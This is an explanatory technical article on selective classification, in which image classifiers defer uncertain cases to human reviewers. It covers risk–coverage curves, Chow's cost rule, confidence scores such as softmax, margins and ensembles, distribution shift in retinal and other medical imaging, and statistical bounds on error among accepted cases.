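# Selective classification and deferral to human review under distribution shift

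## What does it mean for a classifier to defer a case to a human?

In selective classification, a classifier labels the inputs on which it is likely to be right and abstains on the others. When the case then goes to a person to decide, this is called deferral, or often referral in medical papers. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces the idea of abstaining to papers from 1957 and 1970 in which C. K. Chow studied the trade-off between the error rate and the rejection rate.

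Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can cause blindness, but early detection in fundus photographs (pictures of the back of the eye) can prevent the loss of sight. In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) trained a small classifier on top of RETFound, an existing network for retinal images, to separate eyes that need a specialist from eyes that do not. On 366 validation photographs, the classifier missed 3 of the 154 diseased eyes and raised 30 false alarms. Mardhani then removed the 73 photographs, about a fifth, on which the classifier's output was least decisive. Among the remaining 293, it missed no diseased eyes, and accuracy rose from 91.0% to 95.2%, which implies 14 false alarms. The drop to zero misses is weaker evidence than it looks because there were only three to begin with.

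Mardhani also tried a simpler method, lowering the probability at which the same classifier calls an eye diseased. The misses again fell to zero, but there were 67 false alarms. Even so, the two methods send similar numbers of photographs to a specialist. The lower cut-off sends 221 of the 366, all labelled diseased, while deferral sends 216, of which 143 are labelled diseased and 73 are undecided. With deferral, the specialist knows that the classifier left those 73 undecided, and a careful reader can clear the 48 healthy ones among them.

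A classifier can be more accurate on the cases it keeps if it defers those with the most uncertain predictions. Leibig, Allken and colleagues showed this in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017). They ran a network repeatedly on each of 53,576 test photographs, switching off random parts of the network each time, and used the spread of the outputs to measure uncertainty. Accuracy on the remaining photographs was at least 90% when they set aside the most uncertain 20%, and about 87% when they set aside 20% at random.

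### Coverage and selective risk

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, write a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The predictor f gives a label for an input x. The selector g gives 1 for "answer" and 0 for "abstain", usually by comparing a confidence score s(x) with a threshold γ:

g(x) = 1 if s(x) > γ, and 0 otherwise.

*Coverage* is the share of cases that the classifier answers itself, φ = E[g(x)], where E stands for the average over the cases it meets. The deferral rate is one minus coverage. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the answered cases,

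R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ,

where y is the correct label and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In Mardhani's example coverage is 293/366, or 0.80, and selective risk is 14/293, or 4.8%, against 9.0% when the classifier answers everything.

The error rate among accepted cases is the number of errors in those cases divided by the number accepted, but some authors divide the same errors by all cases, including deferred ones. *RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that screens fundus photographs for two dozen diseases, reports both figures and calls the second the marginal unsafe rate. With that rate limited to 5%, the system accepted about 37.7% of cases. At that coverage, a marginal rate of 5% would still allow an error rate of about 13% among the accepted cases, which nobody reviews.

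Moving the threshold γ trades coverage against risk, and plotting risk against coverage gives the *risk–coverage curve*. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) measured points on such a curve for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. The figures here are for an ordinary network with its highest class probability as the score. The last column is calculated from their results.

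| Coverage | Selective risk | Errors left among the answered images (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 6.79% | 679 |
| 0.95 | 4.55% | 432 |
| 0.90 | 2.89% | 260 |
| 0.85 | 1.78% | 151 |
| 0.80 | 1.05% | 84 |
| 0.75 | 0.63% | 47 |
| 0.70 | 0.42% | 29 |

The first 500 deferrals remove about 247 errors, nearly one for every two images, while the last 500 remove about 18. At a coverage of 0.80, about 2,000 images have gone to a human, and the network had labelled about 1,400 of them correctly. As the threshold rises, each additional human review prevents fewer errors, even with a score that works well. A score unrelated to correctness gives a flat curve, like the random control of Leibig and colleagues.

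Researchers often summarize the risk-coverage curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret AURC as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is chosen uniformly at random. Clinics don't choose coverage at random, and medical users tend to put low risk ahead of high coverage, so Liang and colleagues also report the area under only the low-coverage part of the curve. They also warn that a comparison between two scores is fair only if the predictor stays the same, because the curve depends on both the predictor and the score.

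### Chow's rule

Where should the threshold sit? Chow's answer starts from prices. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and a deferral c. Suppose the true probability of each class k given the input, p(k | x), is known. Answering k then has an expected cost of 1 − p(k | x), so the cheapest answer is the most probable class, at a cost of 1 − max p(k | x). Deferring costs c whatever the input. Deferring is cheaper when c < 1 − max p(k | x), that is, when

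max p(k | x) < 1 − c.

If a deferral is a tenth as bad as an error, the classifier should defer whenever its best guess has a probability below 0.9. At exactly 0.9, the two choices are equally good. With two classes, the best guess always has a probability of at least 0.5, so deferring never helps if a deferral is at least half as bad as an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) therefore restricts c, the penalty for a deferral relative to an error, to values between 0 and 0.5.

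The CIFAR-10 figures roughly illustrate the rule. As coverage fell from 0.85 to 0.80, about 13% of the newly deferred images were errors, compared with about 7% from 0.80 to 0.75. At c = 0.1, only the first step is worthwhile, so the sensible stopping point is near 0.80.

In medicine, the two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. Franc and colleagues state the general rule that a classifier should find the answer with the smallest expected loss and defer if that loss exceeds the loss from deferring. Suppose the loss is 20 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a deferral, and let p be the probability of disease. Answering "healthy" then has an expected loss of 20p, and answering "diseased" has an expected loss of 1 − p.

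| p | Cost of "healthy" | Cost of "diseased" | Cost of deferring | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.50 | healthy |
| 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.50 | defer |
| 0.30 | 6.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | defer |
| 0.60 | 12.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | diseased |

If p is the predicted probability of disease, answering "healthy" has an expected loss of 20p, which is less than the 0.5 loss for deferring when p is below 0.025. Answering "diseased" has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is less than 0.5 when p is above 0.5. Between 0.025 and 0.5, the model defers. At p = 0.04, it should defer even though it assigns a 96% probability to "healthy", while at p = 0.60 it should answer "diseased" with a probability of only 60%. This rule needs two thresholds on p because a single threshold on the highest class probability can't reproduce it.

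Often nobody can measure a missed disease and an hour of a specialist's time in the same units. A hospital may find it easier to set a maximum selective risk and maximize coverage, or to set the number of cases its staff can read and minimize risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's, in which the classifier ranks inputs by the expected loss of the best answer and defers those above a cut-off. Only the method for finding the cut-off differs. All three versions assume that every deferral to a human carries the same penalty; rules that model the human's skill drop that assumption.

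### From network outputs to probabilities

Chow's rule requires the true class probabilities, which a neural network does not supply. Its last layer produces *logits*, one unbounded raw score for each class. The *softmax* function turns logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that sum to one by computing exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j) for each class i. Liang and colleagues point out that these numbers often approximate the true probabilities badly. To avoid the softmax, they build margin scores from the gap between the highest logits.

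A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.9, about nine in ten should turn out as predicted. Calibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error. Sulman and colleagues compute it by sorting cases into 15 bins by predicted probability, taking the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, multiplies all logits by one constant before the softmax. It lowered the calibration error of Mardhani's baseline classifier from 0.035 to 0.019, but barely changed that of Sulman and colleagues' main model, which went from 0.123 to 0.126.

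A classifier's calibration is separate from how well it ranks cases by confidence. In Mardhani's experiment, the baseline made the same 17 misses and 27 false alarms before and after recalibration. With two classes, temperature scaling does not change the order of the cases by confidence, so it does not change the risk–coverage curve either. A clinic needs only a good ranking if it defers the least certain fifth of its photographs, but it needs accurate probabilities if it applies Chow's cut-off of 0.9 or the band from 0.025 to 0.5.

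### Ways in which the data can change

Both the ranking and the numbers come from past data. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data used for training or calibration and the data the classifier receives in use. Types of shift differ in which part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) of images X and labels Y changes.

Under *covariate shift*, the images change but the relation between image and correct label, P(Y | X), does not. This can happen when a hospital buys a different scanner or its patients grow older. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) simulated such shifts in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* by varying the mix of scanners in a set of mammograms taken on six machines. For scanner changes, the definition is an idealisation. If the new scanner is too coarse to show a small lesion, the image carries less information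 about the disease, so P(Y | X) changes too.

*Prevalence shift* is a change in how common each class is, P(Y), while the appearance of each class, P(X | Y), stays the same. For example, a model might be calibrated on a collection in which 40% of eyes are diseased and then used in a population where 3% are. By Bayes' rule, a photograph that correctly received a disease probability of 0.30 in the collection should now receive about 0.02. Under the costs worked out above, the model should now label that photograph healthy instead of deferring it. A model that still outputs 0.30 for such photographs will send the ophthalmologist many healthy eyes. Roschewitz and colleagues define prevalence shift with P(Y | X) held fixed instead, but their method resamples the reference data by label until the prevalences match, which fits the usual definition given here.

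Sometimes the true class is missing from the classifier's list of labels. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists a new disease that appears during a pandemic as a case of covariate shift. That description is reasonable if the classifier only has to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. If it has to name the disease, the new one is an *unseen class*, and every label the classifier can assign is wrong.

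The relation between image and label can also change by itself. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) describe one form of this, annotation shift, in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. It can occur when two health centres use slightly different grading scales, or when one relies on senior radiologists and the other on trainees. Retinopathy grades run from 0 to 4, and Mardhani counts 2 and above as needing a specialist. If one centre grades an eye 1 and another grades it 2, the same image has two different correct answers. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than making assumptions about how the change arose or relabelling the images.

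The phrase "label shift" has two meanings in this literature. In statistics, as in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), it means prevalence shift. Liang and colleagues use it for unseen classes. Correcting the probabilities can repair a pure prevalence shift without any deferral, but no correction helps when the model has no label for a class, and abstaining is then the only good outcome.

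### Unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

A selective classifier should defer the inputs it would probably get wrong, whether or not they look unfamiliar. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), a study on glaucoma photographs, defines good deferral this way, as finding the images that the model would probably misclassify. *Out-of-distribution detection* has a different aim, which is to separate inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that do not. The two are easy to confuse because their procedures are almost the same. Both compute a score, compare it with a threshold, and exclude inputs that fall below it.

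The aims of detecting unfamiliar inputs and catching errors coincide when all unfamiliar inputs belong to unseen classes, because the classifier gets every one of them wrong. Liang and colleagues note that work on out-of-distribution detection mostly assumes this case. Otherwise the aims differ. Suppose a model makes 45 errors on 900 photographs from a clinic's old camera (5%) and 10 errors on 100 photographs from a new one (10%). A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would defer the 100 new photographs, 90 of which the model had classified correctly, and leave all 45 errors on the old camera's photographs. Selective risk would fall from 5.5% to 5.0%. A score that ranked errors perfectly would leave no errors after deferring 55 photographs.

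Unfamiliarity is still some evidence that a case should be deferred. Castro and colleagues warn that a model has no guaranteed performance on kinds of variation missing from its training data. The same doubt applies to a confidence score computed by that model. Leibig and colleagues found that their uncertainty measure reacted to unfamiliar images on some tasks but not others. Sulman and colleagues' system first refers photographs whose brightness, sharpness and similar properties are far from those of the validation images, before any diagnosis. For the remaining photographs, it estimates how likely the automated decision is to be unsafe.

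### Two different promises

People who call a selective classifier safe may mean that its error rate stays low over many cases. Sulman and colleagues choose their threshold on a calibration set so that the expected rate of unsafe automated decisions stays below a chosen limit. Their proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that calibration cases and new cases could swap places without changing their joint distribution. A new camera or a different patient population can break that assumption. Even when it holds, the limit applies to the average rate, so an individual patient may still receive an unsafe decision.

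The other guarantee concerns the stability of a single prediction. This kind of certificate proves that no change to the image below a stated size can alter the model's label. The proof requires no assumptions about where the image came from or what other patients look like. It does not show that the label is correct, since a model can label a diseased eye healthy and keep that label under every small change to the photograph.

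## Which confidence score should decide what is deferred?

A classifier that must answer 80% of its cases answers the 80% with the highest confidence scores, so only the order of the scores matters. If three photographs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on one scale and 40, 7 and 2 on another, any threshold on the first scale has a counterpart on the second that defers the same photographs, so the two scores have the same risk–coverage curve. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) therefore conclude in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that recalibrating a score with an increasing function cannot improve selective classification, since it leaves the set of accepted cases unchanged. Sorting scores into bins can make selection worse, because cases in the same bin share one score and the choice among them is random.

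The best possible order puts every error last. In the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, the network made 679 errors on 10,000 images, so with a perfect ranking 679 deferrals would have removed them all. With the highest class probability as the score, about 260 errors remained after 1,000 deferrals. Rabanser and Papernot call the difference in accuracy between perfect and actual ordering the selective-classification gap, and a better score can close only part of it. Let η(x) be the true probability that the classifier's label for x is correct. Let A be the set of cases that the score accepts, and A* the equally large set with the highest values of η. The loss due to bad ranking is

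E[η(x) | A*] − E[η(x) | A].

The rest of the gap would remain even with the best score. For example, if η were 0.93 for every image, the ranking loss would be zero, but deferral would still not lower the error rate.

### Scores from one set of class probabilities

Write p₁, …, p_K for the softmax outputs of a network with K classes. The simplest score is the highest of them, often called the *softmax response*:

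s(x) = max p_i.

This is Chow's rule with the softmax outputs in place of the true probabilities. If the outputs were accurate and all errors were equally serious, no other score could do better.

*Predictive entropy* measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i.

The entropy H(p) of the predicted probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and log K when all K classes have equal shares, so the confidence score is −H(p). Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, which is a drawback here. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, while another has 0.6 for the first class and about 0.13 for each of the other three. Their entropies are 0.69 and 1.11, so entropy would defer the second image before the first. But if the probabilities are accurate, the classifier has a 50%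 chance of being wrong on the first image and only a 40% chance on the second.

Liang and colleagues include a third formula, 1 − 1/Σp_i². The sum Σp_i² is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the class probabilities agree. In their experiments, the risk–coverage curve for this formula almost overlapped with the curve for the highest class probability.

### Disagreement between networks

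An *ensemble* consists of several networks, usually with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network by switching off random units on each run, as Leibig and colleagues did with their retinal photographs. Either method gives J sets of class probabilities for each image, p⁽¹⁾, …, p⁽ᴶ⁾, with an average p̄. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

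H(p̄) = (1/J) Σ H(p⁽ʲ⁾) + [H(p̄) − (1/J) Σ H(p⁽ʲ⁾)].

The first part is the average of the members' individual uncertainties. Researchers usually interpret it as noise in the data, such as a photograph too blurred for anyone to grade. The part in brackets is the disagreement between members, which they interpret as uncertainty about the model. More training data could reduce the disagreement but would not reduce the noise.

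Suppose an ensemble of two members classifies photographs as "healthy" or "diseased". On one photograph, both members give 0.5 to each class. The total entropy is 0.69, and all of it is data noise. On another, one member gives 0.99 to "healthy" and the other gives 0.99 to "diseased". The total entropy is again 0.69, but 0.64 of it is disagreement. The averaged probability of each class is 0.5 in both cases, so both photographs should go to a human, but a score based on disagreement alone would defer only the second. Such a score can also miss errors, because members that learned from the same images can share a mistake and agree on the wrong label.

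An ensemble's confidence score also depends on the order of the calculation. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) describes averaging the members' outputs and then taking the highest probability. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) writes the score as the average of the members' highest probabilities. For the photograph on which the members contradict each other, the first formula gives 0.50 and the second gives 0.99.

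Geifman and El-Yaniv tested Monte Carlo dropout by running a network 100 times on each image, and found no improvement over the highest probability from a single run. At a coverage of 0.80 on CIFAR-10, selective risk was 1.08% with dropout and 1.05% with the single run. True ensembles have done better. Rabanser and Papernot compared four options on CIFAR-100, using networks of three sizes: the highest probability, the same score after temperature scaling, a training method that gradually replaces doubtful labels with the network's own predictions, and ensembles of five networks. The ensembles reduced the gap most, but they require five times the training and five runs for every image. A variant that needs less computation saves copies of one network during training and measures how far their predictions differ from the final network's.

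### Margins

The *logit margin* is the difference between the two highest logits, z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎. Since softmax probabilities are proportional to exp(z_i), it equals log(p₍₁₎/p₍₂₎), the log-odds of the most probable class against the second most probable. Liang and colleagues trace the score to a 1989 system for reading handwritten digits, which used it to reject unclear ones.

An image's highest logit can change when its probabilities do not, because adding the same constant to every logit raises the highest one but leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the constant differs from image to image, ranking by the highest logit alone can reorder the images for no good reason. The margin, which is the gap between the top two logits, avoids this problem because the constant cancels. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on rare diseases, gives this algebra for the gap between the top two candidates,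 but warns that this doesn't make the margin a good score, which only measurement can show.

The *geometric margin* uses the structure of the last layer. All the earlier layers together turn an image x into a list of numbers h(x), its features. The last layer then computes a logit for each class j as z_j = w_j · h(x) + b_j, where w_j is a weight vector and b_j an offset. Liang and colleagues divide each logit by the length of its weight vector:

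d_j = z_j / ‖w_j‖.

Dividing logit j by the length of its weight vector gives d_j, the signed distance in feature space from h(x) to the plane where that logit is zero. The geometric margin is the gap between the two largest distances, d₍₁₎ − d₍₂₎. The idea comes from support vector machines, an older kind of classifier in which a point far from the separating plane is considered safely classified. Dividing by the length stops a class from getting a large lead just because its weight vector is long. But when the lengths differ, the class with the largest d_j need not be the class with the largest logit, so the score can measure the lead of a class that the classifier did not predict. In most of Liang and colleagues' experiments, the two margins performed about equally well.

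With two classes, the highest probability, the entropy and the logit margin all depend only on the gap between the two logits, so they rank cases identically. A clinic therefore gains nothing by switching among them for a two-way screening task like Mardhani's. With three or more classes, their rankings can differ.

### What happens when the logits change scale

Suppose we multiply all the logits of a network by a positive number λ. Every image keeps its label, so accuracy does not change. If g_j is the gap between the highest logit and the logit of class j, the highest probability becomes

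max p_i = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−λ g_j)),

where the sum runs over the losing classes. Now take two images in a four-class problem. In case A, the losing logits are 1, 20 and 20 below the top, so there is one close competitor. In case B, all three are 1.5 below.

| Scale λ | Highest probability, A | Highest probability, B | Logit margin, A | Logit margin, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
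| 1 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

With the original logits, the classifier is more confident about A and would defer B first. After the logits are tripled, it would defer A first. The order changes at λ = 2 log 3, about 2.2, where both probabilities are 0.90. The margins grow in proportion to λ, so B's margin is always larger.

The exponential causes the ranking to flip. At a small λ, the sum is close to the number of losing classes minus λ times the total of the gaps, so the ranking follows that total, which is 41 for A and 4.5 for B. At a large λ, every term except the closest competitor's becomes negligible. Liang and colleagues prove that, as λ grows, the highest probability and the entropy both eventually give the same ranking as the logit margin.

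The right order depends on which probabilities are accurate. If the probabilities at λ = 1 are accurate, the classifier errs on 27% of cases like A and 40% of cases like B, so B should go to a human first and the margin gives the wrong order. If the probabilities at λ = 3 are accurate, the error rates are about 5% and 3%, and the margin gives the right order. The margin gives the same order at every scale, even when that order is wrong. But it does remove the arbitrary choice of scale, which Liang and colleagues point out someone could change to make a softmax score look better or worse.

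In practice, the effect may be small. Temperature scaling is a rescaling of this kind, so it can reorder cases when there are more than two classes. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that it consistently improved calibration but left the selective-classification gap largely unchanged for all three sizes of network. Two images switch order, as A and B did, only if their patterns of gaps are very different. The margin also has a drawback, because a value of 3 is not a probability of being correct and someone has to find the threshold from labelled cases.

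### Four clouds of points

Liang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the scores with four classes of points in a plane. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud with a variance of 0.15 in each direction. The centres lie at a distance of 1 from the origin, one in the middle of each quadrant. The logit for each class is the dot product of the point with that class's centre. This gives the best possible labels, and the boundaries between classes are the two axes. The weight vectors all have length 1, so the logit margin equals the geometric margin. Both are √2 times the distance from the point to the nearest axis.

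At a coverage of 0.80, the margin defers points in strips along both axes, so every point it accepts is some distance from both axes. The highest probability mostly defers points around the origin, where all four classes meet. It accepts some points farther out that lie almost on an axis, where even a tiny shift could change their label.

Two points show why the softmax score does worse. The point (0.2, 0.2) is close to both axes, while (1, 0.1) is very close to one and far from the other. Their highest softmax probabilities are 0.33 and 0.43, so the softmax score defers (0.2, 0.2) first. But their true chances of a correct label, calculated from the shapes of the clouds, are 0.75 and 0.72, so (1, 0.1) should be deferred first, as it is when the margin is used.

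The softmax probabilities are wrong here because the logits have the wrong scale. For clouds with a variance of 0.15, the correct factor is 1/0.15, or about 6.7, but the largest that Liang and colleagues tried was 4. At 6.7, the highest probability would equal the true probability, and no score could do better on these data. The margin would still rank some points incorrectly. It ranks (1, 0.19) below (0.2, 0.2), although their true chances of a correct label are 0.86 and 0.75, because it measures only the distance to the nearest axis and (0.2, 0.2) is close to both. The example is therefore good evidence for preferring margins to badly scaled probabilities, but much weaker evidence for preferring them to accurate ones.

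Liang and colleagues then moved the test points at random to imitate a distribution shift. With shifts of up to 0.5 in each coordinate, the margin remained the best score. The centres of the clouds are about 0.71 from the axes, so a typical point that crosses a boundary ends up just beyond it, where its margin is small. With shifts of up to 2, many points landed deep inside another class's region and were misclassified with large margins, so the margin lost its advantage at high coverage.

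Liang and colleagues worry less about the larger shift because nobody would deploy a classifier that performs so badly when it defers nothing. That is reasonable if someone first measures its accuracy on the shifted data. But a hospital whose scanner changes after deployment may lack the labelled images it needs to detect the drop in accuracy.

### A distance in feature space

In the plane, the classifier works directly on the coordinates of the point, so its margin measures how far the point can move before the label changes. A deep network computes its margin from the features h(x). There, the distance from h(x) to the boundary between the chosen class y and another class j is

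(z_y − z_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖.

It says how far the features must move, and many different changes to the image could move them that far.

Suppose the nearest decision boundary is 2 units away in feature space. If a change of one unit in the image moves the features by at most 1 unit, no change smaller than 2 units can alter the label. If it can move them by up to 100 units, the guaranteed distance in the image falls to 0.02. Without a known limit on this sensitivity, the margin guarantees no distance in the image. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) gives the condition for this guarantee in terms of the logit margin, which must exceed a constant times the network's sensitivity times the size of the change.

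The size of a geometric margin can also be misleading. If we multiply all the features by 10 and divide the last layer's weights by 10, every logit stays the same, but the geometric margin becomes ten times larger. This does not change the ranking of images within one network, so the score still works for deferral. But comparing raw geometric margins between two networks does not show which has the more stable labels.

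### Scores that the network learns

Instead of calculating a score from an existing classifier, one can train the classifier and the score together. SelectiveNet, the network that Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, has a shared body with three outputs. One predicts the label. Another, the selection head, gives a number g(x) between 0 and 1 that decides whether to answer. The last predicts the label of every training image and has no role after training. For a target coverage c, training minimizes

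½ [ r + 32 · max(0, c − φ)² ] + ½ r_aux.

Here r is the average loss of the label output, weighted by g(x), and φ is the average of g(x). The squared term penalizes coverage below the target, and r_aux is the unweighted loss of the auxiliary output. Without the auxiliary output, the network would concentrate on a fraction c of the images before it had learned useful features, and would tend to overfit to the wrong images.

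SelectiveNet is based on the idea that a network can use its capacity better if it does not have to separate images that a human will decide. At a coverage of 0.80 on CIFAR-10, its selective risk was 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network that used its highest class probability as the confidence score, a difference of about 15 errors among 8,000 answered images. On photographs of cats and dogs, SelectiveNet's risk at the same coverage was 0.35%, compared with 0.68% for the ordinary network.

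Geifman and El-Yaniv train a separate network for each target coverage, but their results do not show a clear need for this. When they raised the threshold of the network trained for a coverage of 0.90 until coverage fell to 0.80, its risk was 0.79%, no worse than that of the network trained for 0.80. At a coverage of 0.70, the same network seemed to do worse than the specialized one, with a risk of 0.51% against 0.32%. When they chose the threshold for the ordinary network on its training images, aiming for a coverage of 0.75, coverage on the test images was only 0.64. Choosing the threshold on a separate set of images, which need no labels, corrects this.

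Liang and colleagues compared the scores on the same classifier by training SelectiveNet and calculating the other scores from its label output. On CIFAR-10, the selection head and the logit margin performed about equally, and both beat the highest probability. On ImageNet, a much larger benchmark with a thousand classes, both margins and the highest probability beat the selection head. Part of SelectiveNet's original advantage may therefore come from its classifier, and the learned score does not always justify the extra training.

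Pugnana and colleagues ran the widest comparison, testing 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tables. They divided each method's selective risk by the risk of always predicting the most common class. At a coverage of 0.70 on the two-class datasets, this ratio averaged about 0.363 for the model's highest class probability and 0.365 for the ensemble version of that score, the two lowest averages. On datasets with more than two classes, the ensemble did slightly better, at 0.117 against 0.127. Most differences among the leading methods were not statistically significant, and 8 to 14 methods tied for the top, depending on the coverage and the type of task.

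Some learned scores did badly. One method trains a second model to predict the classifier's loss on each case. On datasets with more than two classes, its ratio was 0.256 at coverages of both 0.99 and 0.70, so deferring more cases did not improve the ratio. The method splits the training data evenly between the classifier and the score, which probably weakens both.

More recent work has not overturned the result. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of confidence scores and feature distances, reports that the large comparisons found simple confidence scores hard to beat on well-trained image classifiers, and that benchmark results for scores added after training vary by classifier. For an existing two-class model, the highest probability is a sensible default. With many classes, the logit margin is worth testing beside it and needs no extra computation. An ensemble is the best-supported upgrade if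 the clinic has the additional computing capacity.

A low selective risk can also hide which cases a score defers. Pugnana and colleagues examined seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the cases. At a coverage of 0.70, 11 of the 18 methods cut that class's share of the answered cases to less than half its original share, and SelectiveNet cut it to about 0.375 of the original. If a screening programme in which 10% of eyes are diseased had SelectiveNet's ratio at the same coverage, fewer than 4% of the eyes the classifier answered would be diseased, and about three-quarters of all diseased eyes would go to a human. This may suit the clinic, but some of the fall in the error rate would come from an easier mix of patients.

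## What can be promised about errors in the cases the classifier keeps?

A confidence score ranks cases by how doubtful they are, but it doesn't show how many errors remain among the cases the classifier keeps. To estimate that, a clinic has to run the classifier on a calibration set, which consists of labelled photographs that weren't used in training, and count the errors among those scoring above the threshold. With a few hundred photographs, that count depends partly on chance. Any promise about future patients has to account for this and also requires an assumption about where those patients come from.

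### A threshold fixed in advance

Suppose the clinic fixes its threshold before looking at any calibration labels. The classifier accepts 300 calibration photographs and gets all of them right. If its true selective risk were b, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent cases would be (1 − b)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

(1 − b)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so b = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

A classifier with a selective risk of 1% or more would make no errors in 300 accepted cases less than one time in twenty. The clinic can therefore say with 95% confidence that the selective risk is below about 1%. When no errors are observed, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of accepted cases, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 accepted cases without an error.

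If the classifier makes k errors on m accepted cases, the bound b is the solution of

Σ (m choose j) bʲ (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ, summed over j = 0, …, k,

where δ is the accepted chance of being misled, 0.05 in the example. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer when the true risk is b. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, build their method on this formula and note that no tighter bound exists in this setting. For the 293 photographs that Mardhani's classifier kept, with an observed selective risk of 4.8%, the 95% bound is about 7.4%.

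The 95% refers to how often the procedure produces a valid bound. If many clinics calibrated this way, up to one in twenty would draw an unusually easy calibration set and have a true risk above their bound. A clinic could not tell from its own data whether it was one of them.

### What it costs to search for the threshold

Usually the clinic has a target error rate, such as 2%, and wants the threshold that meets it with the highest coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv find this threshold by binary search. They sort the m calibration cases by confidence, try a threshold in the middle and compute the bound. If the bound is below the target, they lower the threshold to accept more cases, and otherwise they raise it. The search takes ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps.

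Each threshold tried adds another chance that a bound fails by luck. To keep the total chance of failure to at most δ, each step is allowed only δ/⌈log₂ m⌉. With m = 400 calibration photographs there are nine steps, so each bound must hold with about 99.4% confidence to give 95% confidence overall. The table shows the resulting bounds when the classifier accepts 300 of the 400.

| Errors among 300 accepted | Bound, threshold fixed in advance | Bound, threshold found in nine steps |
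|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 3.6% |

At the same coverage, the clinic would need about 530 accepted cases without an error to get back to 1%. This is a modest increase because the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the calibration set's size.

Geifman and El-Yaniv obtained 78.6% coverage and a selective risk of 0.92% on separate CIFAR-10 test images, using about 5,000 calibration images, a target risk of 1% and δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, coverage was only 21% with a target of 2%. The method doesn't guarantee any level of coverage, so a weak classifier or a poor score leads to many deferrals. If no threshold reaches the target, the procedure still returns the bound it achieved, so the user has to check that bound against the target.

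*Learn then Test* (2021) uses the same binomial calculation to test thresholds on ImageNet, again counting errors only among the accepted images. A clinic that tests thresholds in an order it fixed beforehand does not have to divide δ among them. It starts with the strictest threshold, moves down one at a time, and stops at the first that fails. It can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, which has a probability of at most δ. But a very strict starting threshold may accept too few cases to pass, which ends the search immediately.

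### Limits on an average

Conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos and co-authors developed, gives a weaker promise at a lower price. It applies to losses that can only fall as the threshold rises. For deferral, a suitable loss is 1 if the classifier accepts a case and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. With n calibration cases and a limit α, the rule picks the lowest threshold at which

(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

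With 499 calibration cases and a limit of 2%, conformal risk control allows nine accepted errors, since (9 + 1)/500 = 0.02. A binomial bound on the same rate, at 95% confidence and with the threshold fixed in advance, allows only four.

To prove this, suppose we pool the new patient's photograph with the 499 calibration photographs and know all 500 labels. The lowest threshold that leaves at most ten accepted errors among the 500 is no higher than the clinic's threshold, because the "+ 1" already counts the new photograph as an error. So the new photograph can be an accepted error at the clinic's threshold only if it is one of those errors. If all 500 photographs are equally likely to be the new one, the chance of that is at most 10/500, or 2%.

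Only the last sentence of that argument uses exchangeability. Everything before it is counting, and it holds for any 500 photographs from anywhere.

This limit, like the one Sulman and colleagues put on unsafe decisions, applies to errors as a share of all cases, including deferred ones. The argument does not cover selective risk, the error rate among the cases the classifier keeps, because that rate can rise when a stricter threshold defers a case the classifier had right. The 2% limit applies to the average over possible calibration sets, so one clinic's rate can stay above 2% for as long as the clinic keeps its threshold.

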